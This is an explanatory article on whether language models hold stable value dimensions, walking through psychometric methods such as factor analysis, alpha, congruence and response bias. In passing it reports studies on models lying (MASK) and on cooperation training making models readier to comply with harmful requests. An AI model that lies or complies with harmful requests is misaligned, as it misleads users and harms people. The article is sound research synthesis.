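# Do language models have stable value dimensions or only item-specific responses?

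## What a value dimension is and what would count against one

Research on the values of language models borrows most of its methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that turns test answers into measurements. A researcher gives a model a questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas or a series of choices between outcomes, scores the answers, and summarises them as positions on a few values or traits, such as honesty, care or respect for authority. This summary is useful only if the answers share a pattern that helps predict new ones. Without such a pattern, a score from ten honesty questions is just an average of unrelated answers and doesn't help the researcher predict the answer to an eleventh.

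The Honesty-Humility scale of the HEXACO inventory, a human personality questionnaire reprinted in *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), asks respondents to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large", and another is "I would be tempted to buy stolen property if I were financially tight". Agreement with the first counts towards honesty, and agreement with the second counts against it. If a model rates the first 5 and the second 4, the usual scoring turns the 4 into a 2 and yields an average of 3.5, the score of a mildly honest respondent, even though the model endorsed honesty in one answer and its opposite in the other. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which tended to agree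 with items whatever their content and often affirmed both of two opposed statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted.

### Where an answer can come from

An item is one question, statement or choice put to a model, together with its answer options. A respondent is the source of one row of answers in a study, which may be a whole model or one run of it. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) follows psychology in defining a value as an abstract goal, such as safety or independence, that directs judgments and behaviour. Whether models have such goals is disputed. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, therefore defines a psychological construct in a model as a systematic pattern of responses, without claiming that a mental state lies behind it.

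A value dimension is a quantity that varies between respondents and accounts for their answers to many different items. An item-specific response depends on the particular item and is little help in predicting answers to other items on the same value. It may still be completely consistent across runs. For example, a model could refuse bribes every time and also be willing to buy stolen goods every time.

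Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's position on the trait. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which agreement means more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, on which it means less. The term *b* is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content, and ε is everything left over. On a five-point scale *m* is 3. A thoroughly honest respondent without bias has θ = 5 and answers 5 on bribes and 1 on stolen property. A respondent in the middle of the honesty scale with a bias of +1.5 has an expected answer of 4.5 to both, close to the 5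 and 4 above. The model in the example may therefore have only a bias toward high numbers and no view on honesty that the questionnaire detects. Meyer and colleagues found that this sort of bias is the main source of differences between models on such scales.

Social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good, is harder to catch. A respondent who always gives the respectable answer agrees about the bribe and disagrees about the stolen property, exactly as an honest one would. Meyer and colleagues point out that in their equation it therefore ends up in θ and not in *b*. Balancing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items does not reduce it. The resulting dimension is real, in that it accounts for many answers, but it is mislabeled. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires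 to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end of it were readier to endorse statements about inner experience, and models at the other end were readier to endorse socially desirable ones. The component is clearly a dimension, but there is little reason to call it a value. Inner experience and social desirability, together with four other properties that human raters judged, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were associated with the component, so much of its meaning is still unknown.

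The leftover term ε combines sampling noise, which arises because a model draws its words from a probability distribution, with anything peculiar to how this respondent handles this item. Separating the two requires asking about each item more than once. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales such as arousal, concreteness and morality, five times each. They split every rating into a consensus shared by all models, a constant offset for each model, an interaction between model and word, and noise. The interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. So models do have stable reactions to particular items that neither bias nor noise explains. The interaction's share is best read as an upper bound on item-specific responding,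 because a dimension that matters more for some words than for others would also show up in the interaction.

The equation has no term for the prompt. An instruction to answer as an assistant, an earlier turn in the conversation, or the order of the options can each change an answer. If a study uses one prompt throughout, its estimates of the respondent's trait or bias will include that effect. Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes the noise but not this effect.

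### A stable profile is not yet a dimension

A profile is a respondent's set of average scores on several values or traits. A profile that is stable across runs does not establish an underlying dimension, though researchers often treat it as evidence of one. In a small example that shows why, four models answer two honesty items, and each model repeats its own answers exactly in every run. The answers are rescored so that 5 is always the honest end.

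| Model | Bribe item | Stolen-property item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages do not change between runs, and A scores higher than D each time, but the correlation between the items is zero. Of the two models that refuse bribes, one buys stolen property and the other does not. The same problem can occur with more items. If respondents hold fixed but unrelated positions on *n* items, each with variance σ², their averages still differ with variance σ²/*n*, and a retest will reproduce those differences. High repeatability is therefore as compatible with a set of separate habits as with a dimension. This applies to the correlations of at least .965 between runs reported in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026).

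Rozen and colleagues make the same distinction in statistical terms. The ranking of values by average importance is a first-order fact, and the correlation between values is a second-order one. A model may match the human ranking without matching the human correlations. The reverse is also possible, since answers can vary along a consistent dimension across many runs while the model's position on that dimension shifts with the prompt.

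Another problem arises when respondents give the same answers, because correlations depend on differences between them. If fifty models all answer 5 to both honesty items, the correlation is undefined, and the data neither support a dimension nor refute one. Sühr and colleagues had this problem when they questioned models without assigning them personas. Even at higher temperatures, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, the standard method for estimating dimensions from correlations. Models also give very similar answers on many value questionnaires. The remaining differences may reflect the company more than the individual model. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that answers about care, loyalty, authority and similar concerns grouped by provider, and that OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from the rest.

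### The choice of respondents

A value dimension is a claim about how the respondents in a particular population differ, and studies of language models have used at least three kinds of population. Plisiecki and colleagues compared 50 models. Rozen and colleagues had each of six models fill in a questionnaire 300 times per prompt type, varying the name, description or leading value in most conditions. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, made between 73 and 89 variants of each of three starting models, by prompting or by further training towards a chosen trait.

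The differences come from a different source in each population. Separate models differ in training data, size and their developers' decisions. Personas played by one model differ only in the text of the prompt, and the correlations among their answers may reflect what the model has learned about how different kinds of people talk. Retrained variants differ in what the researchers trained them to do and in whatever else the training examples contained. There is therefore no reason to expect the same correlations in all three. For example, honesty and deference might be positively correlated across models from different developers, because the same companies train for both, but negatively correlated across personas, because many honest characters in fiction are blunt.

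*Stable Personas* (2026) shows how much the choice matters. Several models answered a questionnaire on attention-deficit symptoms while playing people with high, moderate or low symptom levels. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the answers and the model for 0.3%. An analysis of those data would describe the personas but provide almost no information about how the models differ. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) accordingly reports the link between self-report and behaviour separately within and between models.

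Meyer and colleagues defend comparing whole models as the natural choice for anyone who cares about deployed systems, though they grant that what counts as a model "individual" remains open. But Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones, so a large sample may hold few independent cases. A more basic objection, raised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is that language models may not form a population at all, partly because developers release only those that do well in internal tests and partly because the set keeps changing.

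### Two theories of what the dimensions are

Psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, developed from 1992 on, distinguishes ten values, or nineteen in the refined version of 2012, and arranges them on a circle. Neighbouring values serve compatible motives, while values on opposite sides conflict. Self-direction lies near stimulation, and both lie across from conformity. Two broad oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The questionnaire that Rozen and colleagues used has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of the nineteen values, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much the person is like them. Researchers then subtract each respondent's own average rating, so that the scores reflect priorities rather than a general tendency to give high ratings. They have tested the theory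 in nearly 100 countries, which provides an unusually broad human baseline. The theory predicts that people nearly everywhere will, on average, rank care for those close to them above dominance over others. It also predicts correlations between values, which are the part that bears on dimensions, so someone who rates power highly should tend to rate benevolence low.

The Big Five personality traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They are enduring tendencies in how people think, feel and act, and they come from factor analysis of human data, not from a theory of motives. In a good Big Five questionnaire, each item relates to one trait and hardly to the other four, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items point in opposite directions. The Big Five has no separate trait for honesty, which is one reason for the rival HEXACO model.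 *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) explains that the short HEXACO questionnaire measures six dimensions, including Honesty-Humility, with ten items each. Even in people, where honesty belongs depends on how many dimensions the analyst allows. "Tell the truth" is a conscientiousness item in a standard Big Five inventory, but when *Characteristic Characteristics* (2011) sorted that inventory's items into six clusters, the new cluster closely resembled Honesty-Humility, and half of the conscientiousness items that moved to it came from the same facet as "Tell the truth". The human labels are even more doubtful for models. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked models' test answers against six defining characteristics of personality and found none fully met. A value dimension in the statistical sense requires less than personality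 does, and models could have dimensions that match neither theory.

### Five tests

A value dimension should replicate, meaning that the same items should group together in a new set of respondents. Researchers usually judge this by Tucker's congruence, a measure of similarity between two factors that reaches 1 when they match. Hunter and colleagues found three factors in their variants, one of them joining honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Each factor recurred across the three starting models with a congruence of at least 0.92, while random data seldom exceeded 0.58. Two of the starting models are closely related, so this is weaker evidence of replication than three unrelated models would provide. A factor fails the test if it disappears when one developer's models are removed from the sample. Passing is weaker evidence for a value dimension than failing is against one,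 because a response bias also replicates very well.

A value dimension should also persist when the items are reworded. Respondents who score high on one set of honesty items should score high on another set with different phrasing, reversed keying or a different format. Contreras wrote direct statements and short scenarios for the same twelve behavioural tendencies, and the rankings of 25 models on the two formats were unrelated, with a mean correlation of −.067. Scenarios change more than the wording, so they could be measuring something else. If so, a score from the direct statements should not be labelled with the general name of the tendency.

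The third requirement is that a respondent's position, estimated from some answers, should predict its answers to unseen items better than the average answer of all respondents does. Without that comparison, consensus among models would look like success. A related check is whether training on some items changes answers to others. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained three models to rate one Schwartz value lower, then showed them new descriptions of it. Ratings fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points on average, while ratings of other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56. The change clearly extended beyond the training items, but how far is uncertain, because new descriptions of a value are likely to resemble the old ones in vocabulary as well as in meaning.

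For anyone deploying a model, the most important test of a value dimension is whether it predicts behaviour, and the evidence on this differs by method. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, inferred from models' choices how strongly they prefer honest outcomes to dishonest ones, and found that models with a stronger preference lied less often. Contreras compared models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their conduct and found a mean correlation of .09. Such a weak result may reflect a flaw in the questionnaire rather than the absence of a value dimension. Stronger results also need scrutiny. The dishonest outcomes in MASK include lying to a friend, and a question about lying can predict lying even if the model has no broader value of honesty.

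Finally, the items on a dimension should change together under intervention. Psychologists can rarely test this on people, but Sühr and colleagues observe that with models, researchers can change one thing and watch the effect directly. If a single quantity governs the honesty items, training that shifts some of them should shift the rest, and related values should shift in the order the theory predicts. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that steering a model towards one value often moved values far from it on Schwartz's circle. In the experiments of Hunter and colleagues, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would predict. Either result could mean that models have dimensions of their own, or it could come from the training examples, which, as Hunter and colleagues concede, never convey one trait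 alone. The clearest evidence against a dimension would be a model whose answers change on the trained items but on no other item about the same value.

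## How factor analysis extracts dimensions from answers

Researchers have to estimate a value dimension from answers before they can test whether it replicates or predicts behaviour. They usually use factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many items in terms of a few underlying quantities, called factors. Researchers can run it on any table of numbers, whether the rows are people, different models or repeated runs of one model, and it nearly always produces factors.

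### From a table of answers to a first factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. The analyst calculates the correlation between every pair of columns and arranges the results in a square matrix. This step discards the average answer to each item and keeps only the differences between respondents.

The analyst then rescales each item to a variance of 1 and finds the weighted sum of items that varies most across respondents. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance.) This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The second component is the sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of items, so dividing an eigenvalue by that number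 gives the component's share of the total variance.

Suppose a questionnaire has four items and every pair correlates at 0.6. The first component weights them equally, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, or 70% of the total of 4. The other three eigenvalues are 0.4 each.

A component only summarises the answers, noise included, whereas a factor is a hypothesis about what produced them. The one-factor model is:

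$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *z* is the standardised answer of respondent *i* to item *j*, *f* is the respondent's position on the factor, λ is the item's loading, and *e* is the part of the answer specific to that item. If these item-specific parts are uncorrelated across items, then under the model items *j* and *k* correlate at λ*ⱼ*λ*ₖ*. Four items that all correlate at 0.6 therefore have loadings of √0.6, about 0.77, and the factor accounts for 60% of their variance. The principal component's figure is ten percentage points higher, at 70%, because its weighted sum also includes item-specific variance. Principal components thus overstate how much the answers share, especially when there are few items.

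Published percentages can mislead for other reasons. The 47.1% in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues refers to questionnaire scores. They had already reduced each questionnaire to one number, which removed much of the variation within it. In the individual answers to the HEXACO inventory, the first component covered only 28.9% of the variation.

### Choosing the number of factors and naming them

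Most eigenvalues reflect little more than noise, so the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. An old rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because it explains more variance than a single item does, but this keeps too many factors when there are many items. Another method is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, in a scree plot, and look for the elbow where the curve flattens. Parallel analysis depends less on visual judgment. A program generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real data, and the analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random ones. In *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, a study of an Arabic questionnaire, the fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, which is above the old rule's cutoff but below the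 random threshold of 1.33. The researchers extracted five factors anyway, because the questionnaire was based on a five-factor theory.

Researchers commonly use discretion in deciding how many factors to keep. In a single set of human answers, *Three-factor structure for Epistemic Belief Inventory* found seven factors by the eigenvalue rule, five by parallel analysis and three by the scree plot, and kept three. For the questionnaire that Contreras built for language models, parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. Contreras judged that small artefacts of method dominated them and chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine. That choice may well have been sensible, but the number of dimensions in a published result depends partly on the researcher's judgment about which ones are interpretable.

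Even after the number of factors is fixed, the loadings are not unique, because the analyst can rotate the factors and reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts usually choose the rotation that comes closest to simple structure, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the others. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin lets them correlate. Oblimin suits values better, since we have no reason to expect honesty and care to be independent. The choice of rotation affects how many values a model seems to have, because one rotation may produce a large general factor of good conduct where another produces several correlated virtues.

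The analyst names the factors last, without mathematics, by reading the items with the highest loadings on each factor and looking for a phrase that covers them. When factors are uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.32, which *How Older People Experience the Age-Friendliness of Their City* treats as low, corresponds to about 10%. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) gave several models a questionnaire on how students learn. In Gemini's answers, a reverse-keyed item about struggling to pick out the main ideas in a text loaded on the same factor as the items on test anxiety. The loadings would fit naming that factor anxiety, difficulty with studying or a reaction to negative wording.

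### Why a strong first factor leaves the cause open

Researchers often support a scale with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly its items vary together. For standardised items it depends only on the number of items *k* and their mean correlation *r̄*:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

The four items that correlate at 0.6 have an alpha of 2.4/2.8, or 0.86, which most researchers would consider good. Twenty items with a mean correlation of only 0.2 have an alpha of 0.83, nearly as high, because alpha rises with the number of items.

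Now suppose the four items are about honesty, two are reverse-keyed, and the respondents differ only in how readily they agree with statements. That difference makes all the raw answers correlate at 0.6. Correct scoring recodes the two reverse-keyed items, which flips the sign of every correlation between a recoded item and an unrecoded one. Four of the six correlations become −0.6, and the other two stay at 0.6.

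| | Raw answers | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Alpha | 0.86 | −2.0 |
| First eigenvalue | 2.8 (70%) | 2.8 (70%) |
| Factor loadings | 0.77, 0.77, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.77, −0.77, −0.77 |

The negative alpha means that the items cancel out in the total score. The first eigenvalue is unchanged because the component reverses the weights of the recoded items. A strong first factor therefore shows that answers move together, but not why. The signs of the loadings are more informative, because on a sound honesty scale all four items would load in the same direction after recoding. But if all four items had been forward-keyed, the habit of agreeing would have produced an alpha of 0.86 and four positive loadings, just as honesty would.

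Alpha can also be high because respondents fail to draw distinctions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 items about their work. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire correlated too closely to count as distinct, compared with 33% among the employees. They suggest this may happen because a model reads a detailed persona as generally "hardworking" and answers every item accordingly. In a later audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the median alpha was 0.88 for models and 0.81 for people, and the first eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the variance for models and 28% for people. The models' scores therefore look more reliable by the usual standard, even though the models distinguish less between subscales than people do.

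Reading alpha as reliability assumes that a single factor with equal loadings underlies the items, which confirmatory factor analysis can test. The steps above describe exploratory analysis, in which every item may load on every factor. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher states beforehand which items belong to which factor, fixes the other loadings at zero, and measures how far the correlations implied by this model differ from the observed ones. Two common fit indices are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be at most 0.06.

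Sühr and colleagues found high alphas and poor fit in the same data. They had models from 2023 answer a Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. With its earlier answers in context, Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94, but a one-factor model of each trait had an average CFI of only 0.49. Human answers had a lower alpha, 0.87, and a better CFI, 0.79. Since 0.79 is also below the cut-off, poor fit alone does not distinguish language models from people. A more detailed factor model with three facets per trait raised the human CFI to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's from 0.78 to 0.55, which is better evidence that the questionnaire's structure does not carry over to language models.

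### Language models as respondents

Factor analyses of people often use several hundred respondents, while studies that compare whole models may have a few dozen. If a table of answers has *n* rows, one per respondent, its correlation matrix has at most *n* − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, however many items there are. In an extreme case reported by Plisiecki and colleagues, only two of 50 models gave usable answers to every item of a coping questionnaire, so the first component necessarily explained 100% of the variance. For the HEXACO, with 100 items and 31 complete rows, their parallel analysis retained 30 dimensions, the maximum possible. Chance correlations are also large in small samples. If 25 respondents answered 240 items at random, more than a thousand of the 28,680 pairs of items would correlate beyond ±0.4.

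The number of independent respondents is smaller still, since many models are closely related. If four near-copies are all wordy and apologetic, the two traits will correlate across the sample even if they are unrelated among the other models.

Researchers can easily add rows to the table by sampling one model many times, but the correlations then describe how that model's answers vary between samples, not how models differ from each other. Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, took this approach with the Humor Style Questionnaire, which has eight items for each of four styles: affiliative, self-enhancing, aggressive and self-defeating. Münker collected 1,000 sets of answers from each of six open-weight models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and compared them with the answers of 1,071 people. The study used exploratory graph analysis, a method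 related to factor analysis. It links items that remain correlated after accounting for all the other items, then looks for clusters among them. The human answers formed four clusters that matched the four styles. None of the six models reproduced these styles; their answers formed between two and eight clusters, which mixed items from different styles. Mistral 7B produced four clusters in one condition, but with the wrong items in them, so finding the expected number of clusters does not show that a model has the expected dimensions.

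Münker also compared the correlation matrices directly, using cosine similarity across all 496 pairs of items. Samples of 100 people had similarities of 0.78 to 0.89 with one another. The models' similarity to the full human sample averaged about 0.05 and never exceeded 0.16.

These results are weaker evidence about the models than they appear to be. In one condition, each item went to the model in a fresh prompt, with no persona and no record of earlier answers. Each row therefore combined 32 independent answers, so the expected correlation between any two items was zero whatever the model's dispositions. The alphas in this condition, from 0.01 to 0.21, overlapped with those of random answers. In the main condition, the prompt included the previous five questions and answers, and alphas rose as high as 0.62. The questionnaire cycles through the four styles, so after the first round the prompt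 always included an earlier item on the same style, and the model may simply have matched its answer to that item. The study shows that random variation within one model is not organised like the differences between people. Testing whether different models differ along the four styles would require many models as rows.

Some answers in the same study varied too little for the graph analysis, which cannot handle an item without variance. In each condition, two models each gave at least one item the same answer in all 1,000 samples. The analysis never produced a structure for Llama 3.3 70B, so the negative finding for that model rests only on the correlations and alphas. Plisiecki and colleagues removed constant items so that their analysis would run. This is reasonable for studying how models differ, but it drops the items on which they agree most, and these may reflect the values that training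 instilled most firmly.

Similar wording can create a factor of its own. Two of the self-defeating humour items describe going too far in putting oneself down for a laugh, in slightly different words. Any respondent that understands both will tend to answer them alike, even if those answers don't predict its answers to the other six. Models may also recognise what a questionnaire is meant to measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) asked models whether an item measured a given construct. Average F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false matches, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across questionnaires. A model that recognises several items as honesty items can answer them consistently without tending to be honest in other situations.

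### What the safeguards can detect

Researchers can divide their data in half, factor each half separately and compare the loadings. Contreras put fifteen runs of each model in one half and fifteen in the other, weighting the runs so that each model counted once, and all five factors matched closely. The match rules out sampling noise as the source of the factors. But both halves contained the same 25 models, so factors peculiar to those models would have matched just as well, and Contreras does not claim that the five hold beyond this set. Dividing the models themselves would be a harder test, but it would leave only a dozen models in each half. Neither method would expose near-synonymous items, because they correlate in every half.

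Leaving out one developer's models at a time shows whether a factor depends on that developer. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's congruence with the original fell to 0.611. When the typical developer's models were left out, every factor's congruence stayed at about 0.98 or higher. This check cannot detect a habit that all developers train into their models.

The figure in these comparisons is Tucker's congruence, the cosine similarity between an item-by-item list of loadings *a* from one analysis and the corresponding list *b* from another:

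$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 \, \sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Researchers commonly read a congruence of 0.85 as fair similarity between two factors and 0.95 as equivalence. The formula does not subtract the average loading, so congruence is high almost automatically when every item loads positively on both factors. For example, a factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 and one with loadings of 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 emphasise opposite halves of a questionnaire, yet their congruence is 0.80. Searching for the best match among several factors raises the figure further.

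Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected for this by shuffling the item labels 500 times and recalculating the congruence each time. On a work engagement questionnaire, the models' congruence with the human factors averaged 0.86, but shuffled labels gave 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. A work performance questionnaire gave much stronger evidence of a match, even though average congruence was slightly lower at 0.83, because shuffled labels gave only 0.37 and all 30 models with a usable solution beat chance.

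Fit indices can show that a model has too few factors or assigns items to the wrong ones. Contreras's five factors replicated well, but their CFI was only 0.65, and 0.53 when each item could load on only one factor. Contreras regards this as typical of broad personality questionnaires and relies on the congruence instead. Factors can replicate well despite poor fit because an incomplete description of the answers can recur in every sample. But fit indices measure only how well a model reproduces the correlations. In the example with four honesty items, the factor is a habit of agreeing, yet a one-factor model fits perfectly, with a CFI of 1, both before and after recoding.

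## How a preference for one end of the scale imitates a trait

Researchers cannot tell from good fit whether models differ in their traits or in how they use the response scale, so Meyer and colleagues tried to separate the two in 56 models trained to follow instructions. Forty-six have downloadable weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The other ten are proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI.

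The models answered 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five come from the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five personality questionnaire. The other 24 come from a battery on willingness to take risks, which includes questionnaires and choices between lotteries. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people to the personality questionnaire and from 1,507 people to the risk battery. In the main condition, they gave each model every item in a new chat and required it to reply with one of the permitted answers.

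### Separating trait from bias

The method starts from the response equation introduced earlier:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Let *F* be a respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and *R* the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves:

$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

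A stronger trait raises *F* and lowers *R*, while a stronger bias towards high numbers raises both. The covariance of the two averages across respondents is therefore:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The constant 2*m* drops out and the two cross terms cancel. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the covariance is negative, and if they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. When trait and bias are independent, *F* and *R* each have a variance of σ*θ*² + σ*b*². Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

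$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

The same two averages provide estimates for a single respondent:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \frac{F_i - R_i}{2} \qquad \hat b_i = \frac{F_i + R_i}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of an honesty scale that runs from 1 to 5, and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, slightly above the midpoint, and its estimated bias toward the high end of the scale is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. The forward-keyed items alone would give an honesty score of 4.2, while the reverse-keyed items alone would give 2.4 after recoding, which suggests a rather dishonest model. A questionnaire with three forward-keyed items for every reverse-keyed one would give 3.75. Changing the mix of items can therefore produce almost any score between 2.4 and 4.2 without any change in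 the model.

### How much of the difference between models was bias

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse averages, across the Big Five | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.69 to −0.82 |
| Share of differences due to bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |
| Correlation between an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items and its internal consistency | −0.95 | −0.41 |

People who agree that they worry about things tend to deny that they keep their cool, but models that rate the first statement highly tend to rate the second highly too. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item in the personality questionnaire, but they do not explain the result. Without them, the correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74, which corresponds to bias shares of about 78% to 87%.

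Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relationship between size and bias was not statistically significant for any of the five traits. The proprietary models were less biased. The size of their bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared models with the average human, to remove the random error in individual people's answers, and even the proprietary models were consistently more biased than this average. But averaging also cancels the opposite biases of different people, so this comparison probably exaggerates how far models are from a typical person.

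Bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones. The researchers suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, some of the better results on personality may reflect the models' familiarity with the questionnaires.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found contradictory answers in newer models too. The study had nine models answer as the people in existing surveys and counted how often a model's answers to two opposed personality statements fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint. This happened about 8% of the time for people, 21% for Llama 4 Scout and 24% for Qwen3.8-27B, the highest rate of the nine models. The models were playing personas, so these figures do not describe their default profiles.

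### Why a biased scale looks reliable

The response equation also shows how bias inflates internal consistency, which Cronbach's alpha summarises. The covariance of two recoded items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if they have the same keying, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they have opposite keying. In a long scale where a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance is approximately:

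$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

With no reverse-keyed items, all the variance from a preference for one end of the response scale counts towards consistency. When 10% of the items are reverse-keyed, 64% of that variance still counts, and at 30% only 16% does. When half are reverse-keyed, none of it counts, so the remaining consistency comes from the trait.

The models clearly showed this pattern. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was −0.52 on one behavioural task. People were less consistent than models on the unbalanced instruments but more consistent on the balanced ones, as one would expect if people's answers depend more on the trait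 than models' answers do.

Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions, varying whether the prompt included earlier items, whether they used the model's written answer or the scores it assigned to possible answers, and whether they reversed the order of the response options. The correlation between reverse keying and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Dividing the models by size made little difference.

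The result extends the finding from personality to risk, but it is not fully independent evidence against traits. Both the bias share and the loss of consistency depend on the ratio of bias variance to trait variance, so a group of models with nearly identical traits would show a high bias share and low consistency. The evidence from behavioural tasks is also limited, because most of the 29 instruments are questionnaires. In one task, the position of the risky option changed with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that treats gains and losses differently, as people often do, would therefore look biased towards a position.

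Psychologists had a similar problem with attitude questionnaires. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, published in *Psychological Bulletin*, concluded that response bias was a major factor in scores on authoritarianism scales. The items on those scales were ambiguously worded and all scored in one direction. The article interpreted the bias as something respondents fall back on when they are uncertain, and later evidence from language models fits this interpretation.

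### Possible causes of the bias

Meyer and colleagues reject sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, as an explanation. A general habit of agreeing would push all models towards the high end of the scale, but some leaned high and others low. Social desirability does not explain the result either, since it counts towards the trait. In a related study, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that five models leaned towards answering "no" in English, usually even when "no" meant agreement.

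This argument rules out a push towards agreement shared by all the models, but training could still have given different models different biases. The study included only models trained this way, so it cannot show whether the bias was there before. The researchers suggest testing base models, which have not had this training.

Noise is a poor explanation, because each model's bias was stable in direction and size, especially within the same questionnaire. The bias was less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, so a single correction for each model would probably not work everywhere. Contradictory answers also need not be random. In the persona study by Chidichimo and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout contradicted itself far more often than people did, yet it gave the same answer to duplicated items about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

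Reverse-keyed items often contain words such as "not", which language models sometimes misread. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the personality analysis without the reverse-keyed items that contain negation, and the correlations changed by at most 0.08. One of their impulsivity questionnaires, which has negation in only one of its 30 items, also followed the general pattern.

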